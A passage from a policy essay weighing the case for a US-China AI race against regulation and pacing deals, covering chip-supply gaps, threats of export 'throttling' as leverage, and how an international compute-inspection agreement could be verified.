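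As evidence that a lead won't last, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. He concluded that it makes no sense to trade permanent safety for an advantage that disappears in months. But a gap in test scores is hard to convert into months, and the gap in chips is far larger. In a Hudson Institute paper, David Feith reports that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. He cites an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. American companies could use that advantage to build a longer lead in models, although so far Chinese models have stayed close despite it.

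These figures also weaken the case against slowing down, since a country with such an advantage in chips risks less by delaying. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argued that people who expect China to win if America paces its development misjudge China's capabilities. His title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese models are close behind American ones. A defender of the race doctrine can also reply that a lead of a few months might be enough if it came during an intelligence explosion.

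Abiri argued that good regulation often helps companies by removing uncertainty about what the law will punish. Much of the research concerns the environment, and a review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. He overstated the case by crediting environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, which also had a great deal of government support. Small effects are also less reassuring when the lead is short. A rule that stopped a lab's work for 90 days would use up a third of a nine-month lead, while a car maker might hardly notice the delay. But a lab that could keep training its next model during a 90-day review would lose much less.

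Abiri disputed the assumption that deregulation improves national security. He thought it would do more harm than good in the near, medium and long term. He expected it first to leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced AI disinformation. Later, it would make it easier for small groups to build biological weapons, because no one would be required to test what models can do or screen orders for dangerous DNA. In the long term, companies would rush to deploy AGI that they could not control.

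The best reply to Abiri's case for domestic regulation is that American rules can't stop a terrorist from using a Chinese model. This is true, especially of models anyone can download, and it makes his case weaker than he suggests. But it is also a reason to talk to Beijing, as is the AI Action Plan's warning about foreign models. Someone who opposes both the domestic rules and the talks needs another way to deal with the danger, such as better defences against attacks.

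### Using the lead to bargain

The critics closest to the race doctrine want the United States to use its advantages as leverage. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein published a proposal to do this in October 2026, in response to the lab leaders' call for a slowdown and the incidents that preceded it.

Because they expect China to reject permanent second place, they want Washington to seek a mutual deal and be ready to threaten "throttling" if Beijing refuses. A bargain of this kind would go roughly as follows:

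1. The United States offers to slow its own frontier companies if China does the same, on terms that don't fix the present ranking for good.
2. It tells Beijing what it will restrict if there is no deal. This could be chips, chipmaking equipment or trade more widely.
3. Beijing compares the deal with what it could achieve by racing under those restrictions.
4. If Beijing accepts, both countries slow down, and Washington keeps the restrictions in reserve in case China cheats.

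To illustrate the third step with invented values, suppose that an unrestricted race is worth 50 to Beijing, a fair pacing deal 45, and permanent second place 20. Without a threat, Beijing prefers to race. If throttling would reduce the value of racing by 15, to 35, Beijing accepts the fair deal but still refuses second place. The threat therefore works only if the offer is already fairly close to what China wants, so the terms of the deal matter as much as the pressure.

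China's need for chips gives the threat some force. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But Washington already restricts the best chips and tightened its controls again in November 2026, so it has less left to threaten. It could offer to relax existing controls, but many defenders of the race doctrine would consider that the kind of concession they feared.

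The administration hasn't clearly decided what its chip controls are for. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said that American technology controls could move toward deal-making with China or toward strict enforcement, but that a middle path was more likely. A bargain over pacing would need some of both, because Beijing has to believe that the restrictions will hurt if it refuses and that Washington will withhold them if it agrees.

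China can also apply pressure. According to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, Beijing has retaliated by requiring licences for rare earths and other critical minerals, turning export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage. If restricting exports hurt American industry as much as it hurt China, Beijing might doubt that Washington would follow through. Repeated delays would add to that doubt. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that Washington's policy of pausing tariffs for 90 days was losing credibility as leverage.

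Beijing's view of history is another obstacle. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a conversation in Beijing in which the writer told a counterpart that the Cold War superpowers had needed over ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Officials who think this way may see any American offer as a trap, and a threat would probably confirm their suspicion.

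The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested a gentler start to the September dialogue, in which the two governments would define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore what else they might agree on. This avoids a trade war but gives Beijing little reason to slow down if it doesn't already want to.

### The problem of verification

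Trade pressure can't enforce a deal if the United States can't tell whether China is keeping it. McGuire thinks Beijing has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, also objects that governments can't count and cap AI like a class of weapons, and argues that the real competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent.

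Supporters of limits have tried to design agreements that deal with this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, while people kept access to current applications. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposes more intrusive checks in its "Plan A". As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes it, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, companies would train models only in audited clusters, and research would become transparent. These plans focus on the inputs that NIPP considers decisive, so its objection is weaker against them than against a limit on the number of models. But they demand far more openness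 than either government has ever offered.

*Agreements Have a Clock* uses a mathematical model of two competing countries to show why a deal would be both attractive and fragile. Both countries gain from mutual restraint, but if each expects the other to race, both race. If the leader alone slows below the pace of the follower's own research, it will fall behind unless it finishes first. Domestic pacing rules can even raise global risk if they cause delay late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. These results support defenders of the doctrine who oppose a slowdown by American companies alone.

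Inspections also have to become more frequent as a pause goes on, unless the deal limits the growth of computing power. Chip factories keep running during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to match the most advanced existing models. If such a project would take a year with the chips available at the start of the pause, and available computing power doubles every year, the same project would take about three months two years later. Inspectors who checked every six months would have caught it at the start but could miss it completely by then.

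The model's condition is stricter when the two countries are equally capable. An agreement between them holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage, because the other country would then have time to respond.
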